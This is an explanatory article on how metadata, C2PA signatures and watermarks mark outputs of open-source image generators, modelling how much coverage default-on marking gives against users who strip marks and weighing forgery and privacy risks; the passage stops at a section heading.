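# Default-on provenance in open-source generation tools: what it can and cannot do against determined misuse

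## Provenance marks, open tools and how to calculate coverage

Generative AI tools produce images, video, audio and text that many people cannot tell apart from photographs, recordings and human writing. One response is to add a *provenance mark* to each file, which is any machine-readable sign, in the file or on it, that software can use to identify where the file came from. Companies that sell generation as an online service can add these marks on their own servers, where customers cannot interfere.

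An *open tool* is generation software that anyone can download, run locally and change, whether that means its code, its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or both. Its maintainers can ship it *default-on*, so that it marks every output unless the user turns marking off. But users can change the marking code just as they can the rest of the program, and a *fork*, a modified copy that somebody else releases or keeps private, may leave the marking out.

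The main argument for default-on marking is that most people never change a setting, but people who intend harm have a reason to, which is the main argument against expecting much from it. Both arguments can be right, and how much each matters depends on a few quantities that multiply together and on how many of the harmful files come from people who would bother to turn marking off.

### One image, three kinds of mark

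Suppose someone generates a picture of a fishing harbour on a home computer, and the file, harbour.png, carries all three kinds of provenance mark, which few real files do.

*Plain metadata* is unsigned text that software stores in a file beside the content. ComfyUI, a popular open program in which users build an image generator by connecting components on a canvas, writes such text by default. Its documentation page *workflow metadata* describes two entries in each saved picture: "prompt", which holds the steps the program ran, and "workflow", which holds the layout of the canvas. In harbour.png these would include the description the user typed, the file name of the model and the settings. The entries are there so that anyone can restore the whole set-up by dragging the picture back into ComfyUI, and provenance is a by-product. Anyone can also open the file and change "harbour" to "airport",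 or delete both entries, without leaving a sign. The developers warn that the text "is not a digital signature" and that other programs may drop it when they re-save the file.

*Signed metadata* makes the edit visible but does nothing about the deletion. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that publicly calls its marks Content Credentials. The signed record attached to a file is called a *manifest*. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) sets out the minimum for a new AI-made image: a "created" action with a time, the name of the tool and a standard code for the kind of source. Its worked example is an image created by a fictional product, Fabrikam Text2Image 3.5, at 14:30 UTC on 15 March 2026. The code is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", which means that a trained model made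 the whole image without existing media as its main input. The tool's maker can also add the model's type and name, the prompt and any reference images.

Every manifest also contains a hash of the content, a short value that is computed from the data and changes if the data change. The signer then signs the manifest with a secret key, so the check fails if someone alters a pixel of harbour.png or a letter of its manifest. The checking software also checks the signer's certificate against a *trust list* of certificate issuers it recognises. None of this stops someone from removing the whole manifest. C2PA acknowledges this in its explainer for newcomers and recommends adding a second link, such as a watermark, that leads back to a copy of the manifest stored online.

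A *watermark* is an imperceptible signal in the content itself. In harbour.png, it would be a pattern of tiny changes to pixel values that a detector with the right key can find. According to the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), watermarks usually hold either some information about origin or a reference number that a checker can use to look up a fuller record. Because the signal is in the picture, it can survive a change of file format that removes everything stored beside the picture.

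Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) point out in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that a signature should break when someone alters the document, whereas a watermark should remain detectable after considerable alteration. A signature check passes or fails, but tolerating alteration makes watermark detection less certain, so a detector returns a p-value, the probability that unmarked content would show a signal at least as strong by chance. A watermark also has to be hidden in the content's detail. Images and sound have plenty, prose has less, and code usually has less still.

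In fingerprinting, which is often discussed alongside provenance marks, a service computes a code from each output, keeps the codes in a database and later compares found files with them. Fingerprinting adds nothing to the file, so it is not a provenance mark in the sense used here. It also requires a central operator to hold the database, and a program running offline on somebody's own computer has no such operator.

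### The layers of an open tool

An image generator on a home computer combines parts from different suppliers. The *weights* come from whoever trained the model. The *pipeline code* loads the weights, runs them in the right order and turns the result into a picture. The *interface* is the program the user sees, and it normally saves the file. The *hosting site* is where the user downloaded the other parts. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, describe a similar chain from the developer's side, which runs from base model developers to downstream developers who adapt the models, then to providers who build usable systems, and finally to those who deploy them. The organisation best able to build in a provenance mark often doesn't make the program that people use.

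Pipeline code can add a watermark by default. Diffusers, a code library for running image models, has a parameter called "add_watermarker" for the open model Stable Diffusion XL. According to Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, a user who leaves the parameter alone gets a watermark only if a separate watermarking package is installed. So a user can turn the watermark off with one word of code, and a user who never installed the package gets none, even without choosing to turn it off. Diffusion models start from random noise and refine it into a picture, and a developer can also hide a watermark in that starting noise. Although this watermark goes in before the picture exists, it is still added by the pipeline code, so someone who edits the code can put ordinary noise back.

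Plain metadata comes from the interface. In ComfyUI, the component that saves the file writes the text, and the developers give two ways to turn this off: a startup option or a setting under "Server-Config" in the desktop version. The security researcher Marshall, in *API Keys Leaking in PNG Metadata of AI Images*, reported finding no such setting anywhere in the desktop version, though the two accounts may concern different releases. Either way, users have to look for a way to turn it off. Support for metadata also depends on which component saves the file, so it can vary when people use components written by others.

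Developers can also build a default mark into a model's weights. An *in-weights watermark* is one that the model's own parameters produce, so there is no separate marking step to delete. Any interface that runs those weights produces marked pictures, which is why this approach interests people who want marks in open models. Removing the mark means changing the parameters or processing the finished pictures, and either takes more work than turning off a setting. Users don't need special permission to do this, since the weights are a file on their own disk. They can also load another model.

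As a store of downloads, a hosting site generates no output to mark. Its operators control which versions they list, what conditions they set for listing and which copy a newcomer finds first. Users who dislike the conditions can get the same files elsewhere.

Signed metadata fits awkwardly here because the same family of models can produce images that are signed by default on the developer's service but not when people run the models themselves. Black Forest Labs, which develops the FLUX image models, states in *C2PA and Content Credentials in FLUX outputs* that it signs images made through its own online service. It does not sign images that people make by running the downloadable FLUX models, and it does not let third parties use its certificates. Anyone who runs the models independently and wants signatures must set up signing and obtain a certificate.

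Young and colleagues explain that the owner of an ordinary personal computer usually has administrator rights, and so can replace or modify any program, including the one that assembles a manifest. They forecast that malicious content from open-source models will carry no marks at all. This is probably a little too strong, since some people who intend harm will forget to remove the marks, but it seems close to right for determined misuse.

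### What a mark reveals, and who leaves it on

*Traceability* is how much a found file reveals about its origin. The lowest grade shows that the file is AI-made, the next shows which tool made it, and the highest shows who made it. In harbour.png's manifest, the source-type code gives the first and the tool name gives the second. A platform that wants to label synthetic pictures needs only the lowest grade, while a police investigator usually needs the highest.

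Most provenance marks identify the tool but not the person using it. Black Forest Labs' credentials contain the model's name and version but no prompts, account identifiers or IP addresses. C2PA leaves personal identity out of its core standard, partly to protect privacy. A separate specification, Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024), lets people add proof that they control a particular digital identity. Photographers who want credit may well use it, but people making fraudulent pictures will not.

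Susser and colleagues note that a provider could personalise the watermark in images or video to identify the account that generated them, which they treat as a surveillance risk. An open tool running offline has no account for the watermark to identify.

Plain metadata is the easiest kind of provenance mark to fake or delete, but it sometimes identifies the user by accident. Marshall collected 2.49 million image attachments from ten public communities on the chat platform Discord and found ComfyUI metadata in 159,752 of them. In 7,477 of these, nearly 5%, the metadata included the path to a folder in the user's home directory, which revealed their login name. Some paths also contained the name of a video channel, and a few images carried GPS coordinates from a phone photograph the user had put into the program. A login name is weak evidence of identity, since anyone can type any name, but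 combined with a channel name it may be enough to identify someone. Marshall judged that most users were unaware of what their files contained.

Marshall could count the pictures that had metadata but could not know how many of the other 2.3 million came from ComfyUI and had lost theirs, so the scan does not give the coverage of ComfyUI images. It does show that a default can leave a large amount of traceable material when people share files without thinking about them.

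For coverage it matters what sort of person is using the tool:

- The *indifferent user* never thinks about the mark, and so keeps whatever the maintainers chose.
- The *casual evader* removes the mark if that is easy, and otherwise lives with it.
- The *determined misuser* intends harm and will spend effort to avoid being traced.

Casual evaders may have no bad intent. Marshall's scan found 681 pictures that contained working passwords for paid online services, and the article's advice is to delete the metadata from pictures before posting them, using a one-line command it provides. Someone who follows that advice to protect their money also deletes the only sign of where the picture came from.

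Determined misusers don't need to be skilled. Young and colleagues distinguish misusers by sophistication, expecting layered marks to help against hobbyists and state agencies and organised crime groups to defeat every method. But once one capable person has published a fork without marking, everyone else can just download it.

### The coverage formula

*Coverage* is the share of a group's outputs that still carry a readable mark where others meet them. For a group of users *g* it is a product of three factors:

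$$C_g = d \times k_g \times p$$

- $d$ is the share of outputs that come from tools that mark by default.
- $k_g$ is the share of those outputs on which the group leaves the mark in place. Turning the marking off, running a fork without it and deleting the mark afterwards all lower $k_g$.
- $p$ is the share of the remaining marks that survive distribution, when platforms and other people compress, resize and re-save the files.

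The factors multiply because the losses come one after another. Out of 100 images by indifferent users, perhaps 60 come from a tool that marks. If these users leave the mark on 95% of the time, 57 marked images remain. If 40% of marks survive distribution, about 23 reach a viewer with the mark intact. Coverage of the whole population is the sum over groups, each weighted by its share of outputs, $w_g$:

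$$C = \sum_g w_g \, C_g$$

The following example uses invented figures. It sets $d$ at 0.6 for everyone and compares $p = 0.4$ with a case where no mark is lost in transit. For scale, Rijsbosch and colleagues found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% of 50 widely used image systems, though that is a share of systems, not outputs.

| Group | Share of outputs | $k_g$ | Coverage, $p = 0.4$ | Coverage, $p = 1$ | Share of harm |
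|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent users | 90% | 0.95 | 22.8% | 57% | 10% |
| Casual evaders | 9% | 0.5 | 12% | 30% | 40% |
| Determined misusers | 1% | 0.02 | 0.48% | 1.2% | 50% |
| All, weighted by outputs | | | 21.6% | 54% | |
| All, weighted by harm | | | 7.3% | 18.3% | |

Perfect distribution would raise coverage from 21.6% to 54% across the population, and from about one output in 200 to about one in 80 in the determined group. Improving the two factors other than $k_g$ cannot raise that group's coverage much further, because coverage can never exceed $k_g$. If every tool marked by default and every mark survived, coverage would be 90% overall and 2% among determined misusers.

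The population figure also barely changes with that group's behavior. If determined misusers behaved almost like everyone else and left 90% of their marks in place, overall coverage would be 21.8% instead of 21.6%. A survey that found high coverage across all outputs would therefore provide almost no evidence about the people policymakers most want to trace.

Weighting users by the harm they cause gives a more relevant measure of coverage. If indifferent users cause 10% of the harm, casual evaders 40% and determined misusers 50%, coverage falls to 7.3%, and casual evaders supply about two thirds of it. Raising the casual evaders' $k_g$ from 0.5 to 0.8, for instance by making the mark more tedious to remove, would increase harm-weighted coverage from 7.3% to 10.2%. Doubling the determined group's $k_g$ from 0.02 to 0.04 would increase it only to 7.6%. The harm shares are the least certain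 inputs in the table, and if determined misusers cause 90% of the harm, the total would be much lower.

Coverage counts marks that someone could read, but a mark helps trace a file only if someone checks it. Susser and colleagues ask whom watermarks are meant for. They describe how Google offers a public detector for its own watermark, while Meta uses marks to label content on its platforms without giving the public a similar tool. If checkers looked at one file in ten, chosen at random, the 21.6% coverage in the example would mean they identified about 2% of AI-made files.

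The formula uses a single $d$ for every group, which assumes that people choose software without regard to marking. That is probably true of indifferent users, but a misuser who learns that a popular program marks its pictures can switch to one that never did, so $d$ may fall for misusers while it rises for everyone else. The distribution factor could also differ between groups, since a forger chooses where to post. But marks might deter some people from making harmful files, a benefit that counting surviving marks would not measure. Young and colleagues considered deterrence among the possible effects and, for some kinds of harm, expected little benefit from any single method.

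### What a missing mark tells a checker

How strongly a missing mark suggests that a picture is real depends on coverage, the share of AI-made pictures that carry marks.

Suppose 300 of every 1,000 images in circulation are AI-made and coverage is 21.6%. Then about 65 images carry marks. The other 935 carry none, and 235 of those are AI-made, so an unmarked image is still AI-made with a probability of about 25%. Before looking for a mark, the checker would have put it at 30%. At 54% coverage the probability falls to about 16.5%. If $a$ is the share of images that are AI-made, the general rule is:

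$$P(\text{AI-made} \mid \text{no mark}) = \frac{a(1 - C)}{1 - aC}$$

This assumes that no real photograph carries an AI mark, which is optimistic. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a real photograph. The photograph then carries an accurate record of AI use and looks synthetic to a careless reader.

The calculation also treats every AI-made image as equally likely to be marked. A checker who suspects a determined misuser should use the coverage for that group, 0.48%. For these images, which are the most likely to do damage, a missing mark lowers the probability that they are AI-made only from 30% to 29.9%.

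Asked whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, C2PA's explainer begins its answer with "Maybe" and advises against drawing any conclusion from the presence or absence of credentials alone. This is sound advice because coverage is low. Black Forest Labs says a search for its credentials can fail because the image came by a route that does not support them or because a later service removed them, and the checker cannot tell which applies.

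Susser and colleagues point out that a missing mark is grounds for suspicion only if genuine content is marked too. In the example above, if cameras signed 90% of real photographs and all those marks survived, 70 real images and 235 AI-made ones would lack a mark, so an unmarked image would have a 77% chance of being AI-made. Stripping a mark would then make a file look more suspicious. But nearly a quarter of the unmarked images would be genuine, and Young and colleagues worry about this kind of content, such as footage of human rights abuses filmed by people who lack the right equipment.

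Several experiments have tested how ordinary viewers react when only some AI images carry visible labels, of the sort a platform might display after reading a provenance mark. In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts each, six of them with AI-made or AI-altered images. In the groups that saw labels, three of those six images were labelled. The labels lowered the perceived authenticity of labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabelled images by about a fifth as much.

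Some increase in trust in the unlabelled posts was reasonable there, because only three of the nine contained AI images, compared with half of all the posts. But the extra trust also went to those three.

Other results are mostly similar. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments with 11,044 respondents, in which partial labelling again made unlabelled content seem more authentic. CISPA, a German research centre for information security, reported that participants in its study relied heavily on whether a label was present and more often believed unlabelled content even when it was false. *It Works When It Works*, which tested political images, found only limited evidence of the effect. The effect seems real but small, at least at the levels of exposure tested, and to the extent it exists, it favours people who remove the marks from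 their content.

Counting marks across a whole platform avoids some of these problems. Susser and colleagues prefer it to judging single files and compare it to testing a city's wastewater for disease. In the example, 6.5% of images carry a mark, and an auditor who knows that coverage is 21.6% can divide 6.5 by 21.6 to get the true AI-made share of 30%. The estimate is only as accurate as the coverage figure. An auditor who believed coverage was 15% would conclude that 43% of the images were AI-made.

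## Signing in software that anyone can rebuild

Signed metadata is the only kind of provenance mark that a stranger can check and attribute to a named signer. It works only while the signer keeps the private key secret, and an open-source tool has no obvious place to hide that key.

### From assertion to verdict

A paper that C2PA's technical working group wrote to answer common criticisms describes how a program signs a file such as harbour.png (C2PA, 2025).

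1. The program collects *assertions*, which are individual statements about the file. C2PA defines 20 standard types and requires two of them in every manifest. One lists actions, here "created" with the code for AI-made media. The other is the *hard binding*, a hash that ties the manifest to this particular file.
2. The program builds a *claim*, a short structure that connects the assertions to the signer.
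3. It signs the claim with its private key, the secret number.
4. It attaches a certificate, in the same format that websites use, in which a certificate authority vouches for the holder of the matching public key.

In symbols, let $x$ be the content, $a_1, \dots, a_n$ the assertions, $H$ the hash function and $sk$ the private key. One of the assertions contains $H(x)$. The program computes

$$c = (H(a_1), \dots, H(a_n)), \qquad \sigma = \text{Sign}_{sk}(c)$$

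and a checker with the public key recomputes the hashes and tests $\sigma$ against $c$. Changing a pixel changes $H(x)$, which then disagrees with the hard binding. Correcting the hard binding changes $c$, and then $\sigma$ fails. To get past this, a forger has to produce a new $\sigma$, which takes $sk$.

The hash skips some byte ranges, partly because the manifest itself usually sits inside the file.

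Certificates expire, so the program can also ask a timestamp authority to confirm that the signed file existed at a certain time. C2PA also recommends recording whether the issuer had revoked the certificate. Both steps need an internet connection, but C2PA allows a program to do them later.

The docs.rs documentation for a C2PA code library lists three results a checker can return. "Invalid" means the manifest is malformed or a check failed. "Valid" means the manifest is well formed and its cryptographic checks pass. "Trusted" means the manifest is valid and its certificate traces back to an issuer on the trust list. Anyone can reach "valid" with a certificate they made themselves, so nearly all the evidential value comes from the step from "valid" to "trusted".

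Even a "trusted" result does not show that the assertions are true. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that the check can show that a protected assertion has not changed since signing, but cannot reveal events that nobody recorded.

To get a trusted certificate, the maker of a product has to pass C2PA's conformance programme. Applicants sign a legal agreement and submit diagrams and documents, according to *C2PA conformance program*, a guide from the Content Authenticity Initiative, the Adobe-led group that publishes open-source C2PA code. The documents must cover how the product creates and stores its keys and how it prevents abuse. C2PA then decides which of two assurance levels is the highest the product can claim, and each certificate records a level. The list of issuers is short, with 26 certificates on it in 2026 by the blogger Goedecke's count.

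Price is becoming less of an obstacle. Leo Grove, who runs the certificate authority SSL.com, announced in *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates* that conforming products can get a level 1 certificate free for a year, with up to 10,000 timestamps. An open project with a legal entity behind it might qualify. But its forks are different products that nobody has evaluated, and the maintainers would still have to explain how they prevent abuse of a key in a program that any user can rebuild.

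### Two false marks from one copied key

*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) defines a provenance scheme as unforgeable if nobody can produce content traced to a source without knowing that source's secret key. If a maintainer puts the key in public code, the scheme offers no protection against forgery from the day of release, because anyone can read the key.

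The Content Authenticity Initiative's guide *Signing manifests* points developers to a harmless example of shared signing keys, the sample certificates and keys that come with its code for testing. Wagner (2025), a software developer, published the details of one such signature, which lists the issuer as "C2PA Test Signing Cert". The cryptography is sound, but the signature identifies nobody because anyone can get the key. If a trusted key were in a public repository, its signatures would soon be about as useless for identifying the signer.

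Hiding the key in the official download and leaving it out of the source code is little better, because the owner of a PC can debug any program on it to extract the key. If the maintainers withhold the key altogether, every copy a user builds from the code produces unsigned pictures.

Newer cryptography still depends on a secret. The system in *PP-Mark* (2026) attaches a mathematical proof of about 2.8 MB to an image so that anyone can check its watermark without the owner's private detector. But an attacker who obtains the producer's key can issue valid proofs under the producer's identity, and deleting the proof leaves the image unverified.

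A forger can use a copied key in two directions. They can sign a fake as an untouched photograph, or sign a genuine photograph as AI-made. The second has the same effect as the trivial AI edit described earlier, and a short calculation shows how much it weakens a mark. Let $f$ be the share of genuine images that carry a false AI mark. With $a$ and $C$ as before,

$$P(\text{AI-made} \mid \text{mark}) = \frac{aC}{aC + (1 - a)f}$$

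With the invented figures used earlier, $a = 0.3$ and $C = 0.216$, and with false marks on 1% of genuine images ($f = 0.01$), a marked image has a 90% probability of being AI-made. But forgers would choose the photographs they want to discredit. Among those, $f$ might be 20%, and the probability would fall to 32%, barely above the 30% a checker would assume without looking for a mark. If $f$ equalled $C$, finding a mark would not change the checker's estimate.

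### Other places to keep the key

Developers of open tools have several alternatives to a shared key. The table compares how each one behaves.

| Where the key is | Highest grade of traceability | What a fork loses by dropping it | How someone could make a false mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote signing service | Tool, or person if users log in | The signature; the pictures stay the same | Send in the hash of any file |
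| One certificate per user | Person, to the issuer | The signature and any link to the user | Sign false assertions under one's own certificate |
| Device hardware | Tool or device | The signature, which a modified program may be unable to get anyway | Feed the approved program a false input, or call the key from another program |
| Self-signed certificate | Same key behind several files | Very little, since a fork can make its own | Create a certificate under any name |
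| Online account | Control of an account | The link to the account | Use a throwaway or stolen account |

With a *remote signing service*, the key never leaves the operator's server. DigiCert's *Explanation of the signing mechanism and sample code* describes a program that sends a hash and gets a signature back, so the service never receives the picture. In *Adding and signing a manifest*, the Content Authenticity Initiative warns developers against a service that will "sign this blob" for anyone logged in, and advises tying each request to a particular content hash.

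The maintainers of an image generator could go further and have the server write the assertions itself, always with the code for AI-made media. Nobody could then use the service to pass off a fake as a photograph. People could still get a real photograph marked as AI-made, because a hash does not show what made the picture. The server also can't easily tell a fork from the original, since a fork can send identical requests. This helps honest forks, which can keep signing.

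Truepic, a provenance company, tried server-side signing with Hugging Face and the watermarking firm Steg.AI. *Identifying AI-generated content from open source models* describes a demonstration in which a server ran Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open model, and signed each picture right after generation, with "Hugging Face Demo" as the signer. A watermark let users recover lost credentials. The demonstration avoided the hash problem because the same server made and signed the picture, but this made it an online service built on an open model. For people who generate at home, remote signing means going online for every picture, leaving a record with the operator and depending on someone to pay for the server indefinitely.

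Issuing one certificate per user limits the damage from a leak to one person's key. Users can still sign false assertions, but only under their own certificates. A certificate authority that verified identities could name the person responsible. This provides the strongest traceability, but a determined misuser would not enrol.

A key stored in device hardware is hard to copy. Young and colleagues think signing with such a key is workable on current phones, because Android and iOS shield an app from the phone's owner and can report whether the expected signing program is running unmodified. It is much harder on a PC, where the hardware keeps the key on the machine but can do little to stop an unauthorised program from using it. Fixing this might require developers to move parts of their applications into protected areas, restrict signing to a list of known programs and stop users from adding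 their own assertions. A user could still rebuild the open tool, but the rebuilt copy could not sign because it would not be on the list.

Signing can fail even on a closed device such as a camera. In 2025 a tester, Adam Horshack, got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) covered a later example in which the signed file was an exact digital copy of an AI image, not a photograph of a screen. Nikon suspended the service, but cameras that already had certificates could keep signing as long as their owners didn't connect them to Nikon's cloud. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that the company would withdraw every certificate it had issued, so honest users would lose theirs too. An open program on a PC would give attackers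 many more places to look for such a flaw.

A self-signed certificate needs no issuer and works offline. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes its best use, which is to let people recognise an artist's work without learning the artist's name. The artist publishes the certificate on a website, and anyone can compare it with the one in a file. Without outside confirmation like this, the signatures show only that the same key signed several files.

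An online account can supply that confirmation. The identity assertion from Creator Assertions contains a second signature, separate from the tool's, with which a credential holder vouches for chosen parts of the manifest. Bray (2025) notes in *More C2PA* that Adobe lets people connect LinkedIn, Instagram and the identity service Clear, and asks for Bluesky and Fediverse accounts as well. This evidence is only as reliable as the account behind it, and someone planning a fraud may use a newly created one.

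### Two add-ons for ComfyUI, and Microsoft Paint

*Comfy C2PA Signer* (2025) describes a signing component for ComfyUI built by Starling Lab, a research group at Stanford. When ComfyUI finishes a picture, the component attaches a manifest that flags the picture as AI-generated and can name the models, the settings and the author. In principle, that covers all three grades of traceability. How much a checker should trust the manifest depends on the certificate used to sign it, and a manifest signed with a hobbyist's home-made certificate rates no higher than "valid". A forger with the same component could sign a picture under another author's name. A fork could remove the component without losing any function that an indifferent user would notice.

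Provcheck version 1.4.0 adds a similar component that runs offline. According to ComfyUI Wiki's *Provcheck Adds a C2PA Watermark Node for ComfyUI*, it places an open watermark in images or audio and can attach a signature tied to the user's handle on the social network Bluesky. The best-supported claim is about who signed the file, or at least which account did, because others can look up the handle and a forger would need control of the account to sign as its owner. The watermark is weaker evidence, since anyone can download the software that writes it. Provcheck's maintainer warns that the component is not a deepfake detector and recognises only files that already carry marks.

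Users have to find and install both components, so neither is default-on. Starling Lab says no ComfyUI output carried Content Credentials before its component existed, and Black Forest Labs doesn't sign pictures that people make with its downloadable models. So for signed metadata, $d$ is probably close to zero among locally run open tools. The people who do sign are mostly those who want credit or have a reason to be open about using AI.

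Microsoft Paint is a useful closed-source comparison because it generates some pictures on the user's own machine and still marks them with an identifier from a server. Li (2026) reverse-engineered the program in *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks*. Paint sends the user's prompt to a Microsoft server for moderation. The server returns the moderated prompt and a GUID, a 16-byte number meant to be unique. The PC then generates the picture and writes the number into the pixels as a watermark. If it can't write the watermark, Paint reports an error and withholds the picture. Paint's setting for a visible Copilot logo doesn't affect the hidden watermark.

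An outsider who finds the picture learns nothing from the number alone, but Microsoft might learn a good deal if it records which request received which number. Paint's watermark would then be the only one of the three marks that could lead to a person who never chose to identify themselves.

Paint's watermark may also be forgeable. Li found that the hidden message consists of a fixed byte, the 16-byte number and a checksum, which is the sum of the number's bytes modulo 256. A checksum catches accidental errors, but anyone can compute one. Someone able to call Paint's watermarking function could probably copy the number from another user's picture into their own, which would lead an investigator who relied on it to the wrong person.

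An open tool could copy the whole arrangement, including the refusal to release unmarked pictures. But a fork could delete the few lines of code that enforce this refusal, and it would lose only the server's moderation, which a misuser would not want anyway.

### The 2026 critique of C2PA

Most of these arrangements assume that once a key leaks, the issuer can revoke its certificate and checkers will stop accepting it. In April 2026, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, Hacker Factor and the US National Security Agency reported in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that this often fails. They concluded that C2PA did not meet its own security goals and should not yet be used for high-stakes purposes such as journalism or legal evidence.

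The researchers attribute two goals to C2PA. Checkers should detect tampering with the manifest and changes to the part of the file that the hash covers. The researchers think any such system needs three more: the signing program and the checker should agree on the time of signing, different checkers should agree with each other, and checkers should detect a change anywhere in the file.

Golaszewski and colleagues argue that a failure of revocation defeats all five, because an attacker with a compromised key can then sign anything. For privacy reasons, C2PA made the revocation check optional and permits it only through a live query to the issuer. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that a downloadable list of revoked certificates, which C2PA forbids, would be more private. They give the example of Horshack's Nikon image. Months after Nikon revoked the certificate, Adobe's checker still reported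 the signature as valid while another conforming checker reported it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. If an open tool's key leaked, false marks would likewise continue to pass in some checkers even after the maintainers had done everything right.

The other failures matter less for image generators, though they are easy to demonstrate:

- Nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so the researchers could replace it without breaking the signature.
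- Google's Pixel 10 Pro left GPS coordinates in a byte range that the hash skips, so they could give a photograph a false location.
- An image from a pilot project of Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although the file had not changed.

C2PA's supporters had made their general case before the critique came out. The working group's 2025 paper argues that certificates of this type have a track record of more than 30 years, that C2PA never promised to judge whether provenance data is true, and that faulty products are a matter for the conformance programme. C2PA's *FAQs* call faking Content Credentials "an infeasible task with today's technology", because it would require breaking current cryptographic standards.

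The last claim is true of the underlying cryptography, which Golaszewski and colleagues agree is well tested, but it is misleading about the system, because Horshack got a false signature without breaking any of that cryptography. Blaming faulty products has some merit where checkers have bugs, but it doesn't answer the point about revocation, because a checker can skip an optional step and still conform to the standard.

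The two sides also disagree about the conformance programme. C2PA's working group says that the programme allows third-party testing. The critics say that certification relies largely on applicants' self-reports, without source code review, and that the programme sets no security requirements for checkers. The Content Authenticity Initiative describes a process involving diagrams, documents and conversations with staff, which seems closer to the critics' account. Goedecke takes a middle position, arguing that tricking a camera is feasible but that C2PA is otherwise fairly robust because checkers must trace a certificate back to the trust list.

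Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporated some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns.

### Credentials that contradict the watermark

If a legitimate signing tool accepts false descriptions, a dishonest signer needs neither a leaked key nor a faulty checker. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* with 500 images from Stable Diffusion XL. They switched off the model's built-in watermark, added a stronger one, Meta's Pixel Seal, and signed each image twice. In one manifest, they declared that a trained model had created the image. In the other, they described an edit made in a program called PhotoEditor and left out the code for the source type.

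All 500 misleading manifests passed the cryptographic check, although the images' watermarks showed that they were synthetic. The researchers then uploaded the same picture with each type of manifest to Content Credentials Verify, a public checking site. The site identified the picture as AI-generated when it had the honest manifest and as human-edited when it had the misleading one. In both cases the site's only warning was that it didn't recognise the issuer, because the researchers had made their own certificate. Signing with an ordinary editing program that had a trusted certificate would have avoided that warning.

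Nemecek and colleagues say that C2PA's specification permits the omission, but C2PA's guidance for a new AI-made image does call for a "created" action with the source-type code. The misleading manifest got around this by listing the picture as an edit. No checker can detect that from the manifest alone, so the guidance makes little difference in practice.

They propose that checkers read both marks and flag any file whose watermark indicates AI but whose valid manifest doesn't. Their version classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including those compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. The lowest share of watermark bits recovered after any of these changes was 90%, against a threshold of 75%. The perfect score reflects a favourable set-up, in which the researchers used one robust watermark and controlled both signing and detection.

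The check would take little work to add, and it would probably catch casual evaders who export a marked picture from an editing program and assume that the new credentials replace the old mark. But it works only if the watermark survives. If someone generates a picture with a fork that adds no watermark and then signs it as an edit, nothing in the file contradicts the credentials. Nemecek and colleagues regard this case as arguably more dangerous than the contradiction they studied.

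Young and colleagues expect signing on home computers to produce AI content without manifests and genuine content marked as synthetic, and they worry that this will damage the reputation of manifests signed on secure servers. They recommend certificates that record how secure the signing environment was, which C2PA has supported since version 2.3, and displays that make the difference clear. If both are adopted, a picture signed by an open tool on a PC would carry a visibly weaker credential, which seems about right.

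### Who pays when a mark names a person

Naming the user would make a mark more useful to investigators but would also endanger some honest users. WITNESS, a human rights group that generally supports provenance technology, published a report on this in July 2026, built around seven fictional scenarios.

Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes one of them at length. A documentary filmmaker installs editing software and enters her name, email address and country. By default, the software uses the Creator Assertions extension to add her account details to the credentials of every file she exports. The option to turn this off is in an advanced panel she has never opened. Months later she films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but the file contains her name.

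In the terms used here she is an indifferent user, and the default works on her as its designers intended. The problem with putting identity into a default-on mark is that it identifies people who never look at the settings, while determined misusers turn it off. The same difference in $k_g$ that limits the benefit of marking also means that most of the loss of privacy falls on people who have done nothing wrong.

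Leaving names out does not fully solve the problem. In another scenario, a human rights organisation signs footage from a conflict zone without personal details, using the same software as for its public archive. A government searches published manifests for that software's signature, finds the archive and identifies the organisation. Because few other people in the region used the program, its name identified the organisation almost as well as the organisation's own name would have. An open tool with few users, or a fork that signs under its own name, would expose its users in the same way.

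Signing can also create a server record that links a device, a place and a time to a particular file, when the software fetches a timestamp or checks a certificate's status. Checking somebody else's file can create the same kind of record. This is a drawback of remote signing for people who work in high-risk places with poor connections, the group for whom Young and colleagues call for offline signing.

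The danger could come from governments as well as from software design. WITNESS points out that C2PA's specification doesn't prevent a state from requiring journalists to register their identity before their work can carry verified credentials. Mahsa Alimardani, an associate director at WITNESS, stated the principle as "authenticity infrastructure cannot become surveillance infrastructure", according to *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026), the organization's summary of its July meeting.

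Paquin, who also worked on the Microsoft study, compares ways of signing that reveal less about the signer. Google gives each photograph from a Pixel 10 a new certificate, so a stranger can't tell that two pictures came from the same phone, although the issuer still can. Newer signature schemes would also keep the issuer from linking the pictures, but the current specification doesn't support them. A zero-knowledge proof, which proves a fact without revealing the data behind it, could show that a trusted certificate signed the file without showing which one. Paquin has built a prototype, but today's checkers would have to be modified to read its output.

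These methods protect a dissident and a fraudster equally. An issuer that can't recognise its own certificates would also find it hard to tell which one to revoke after someone misused it.

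## Removal tests: how much effort each kind of mark costs an adversary

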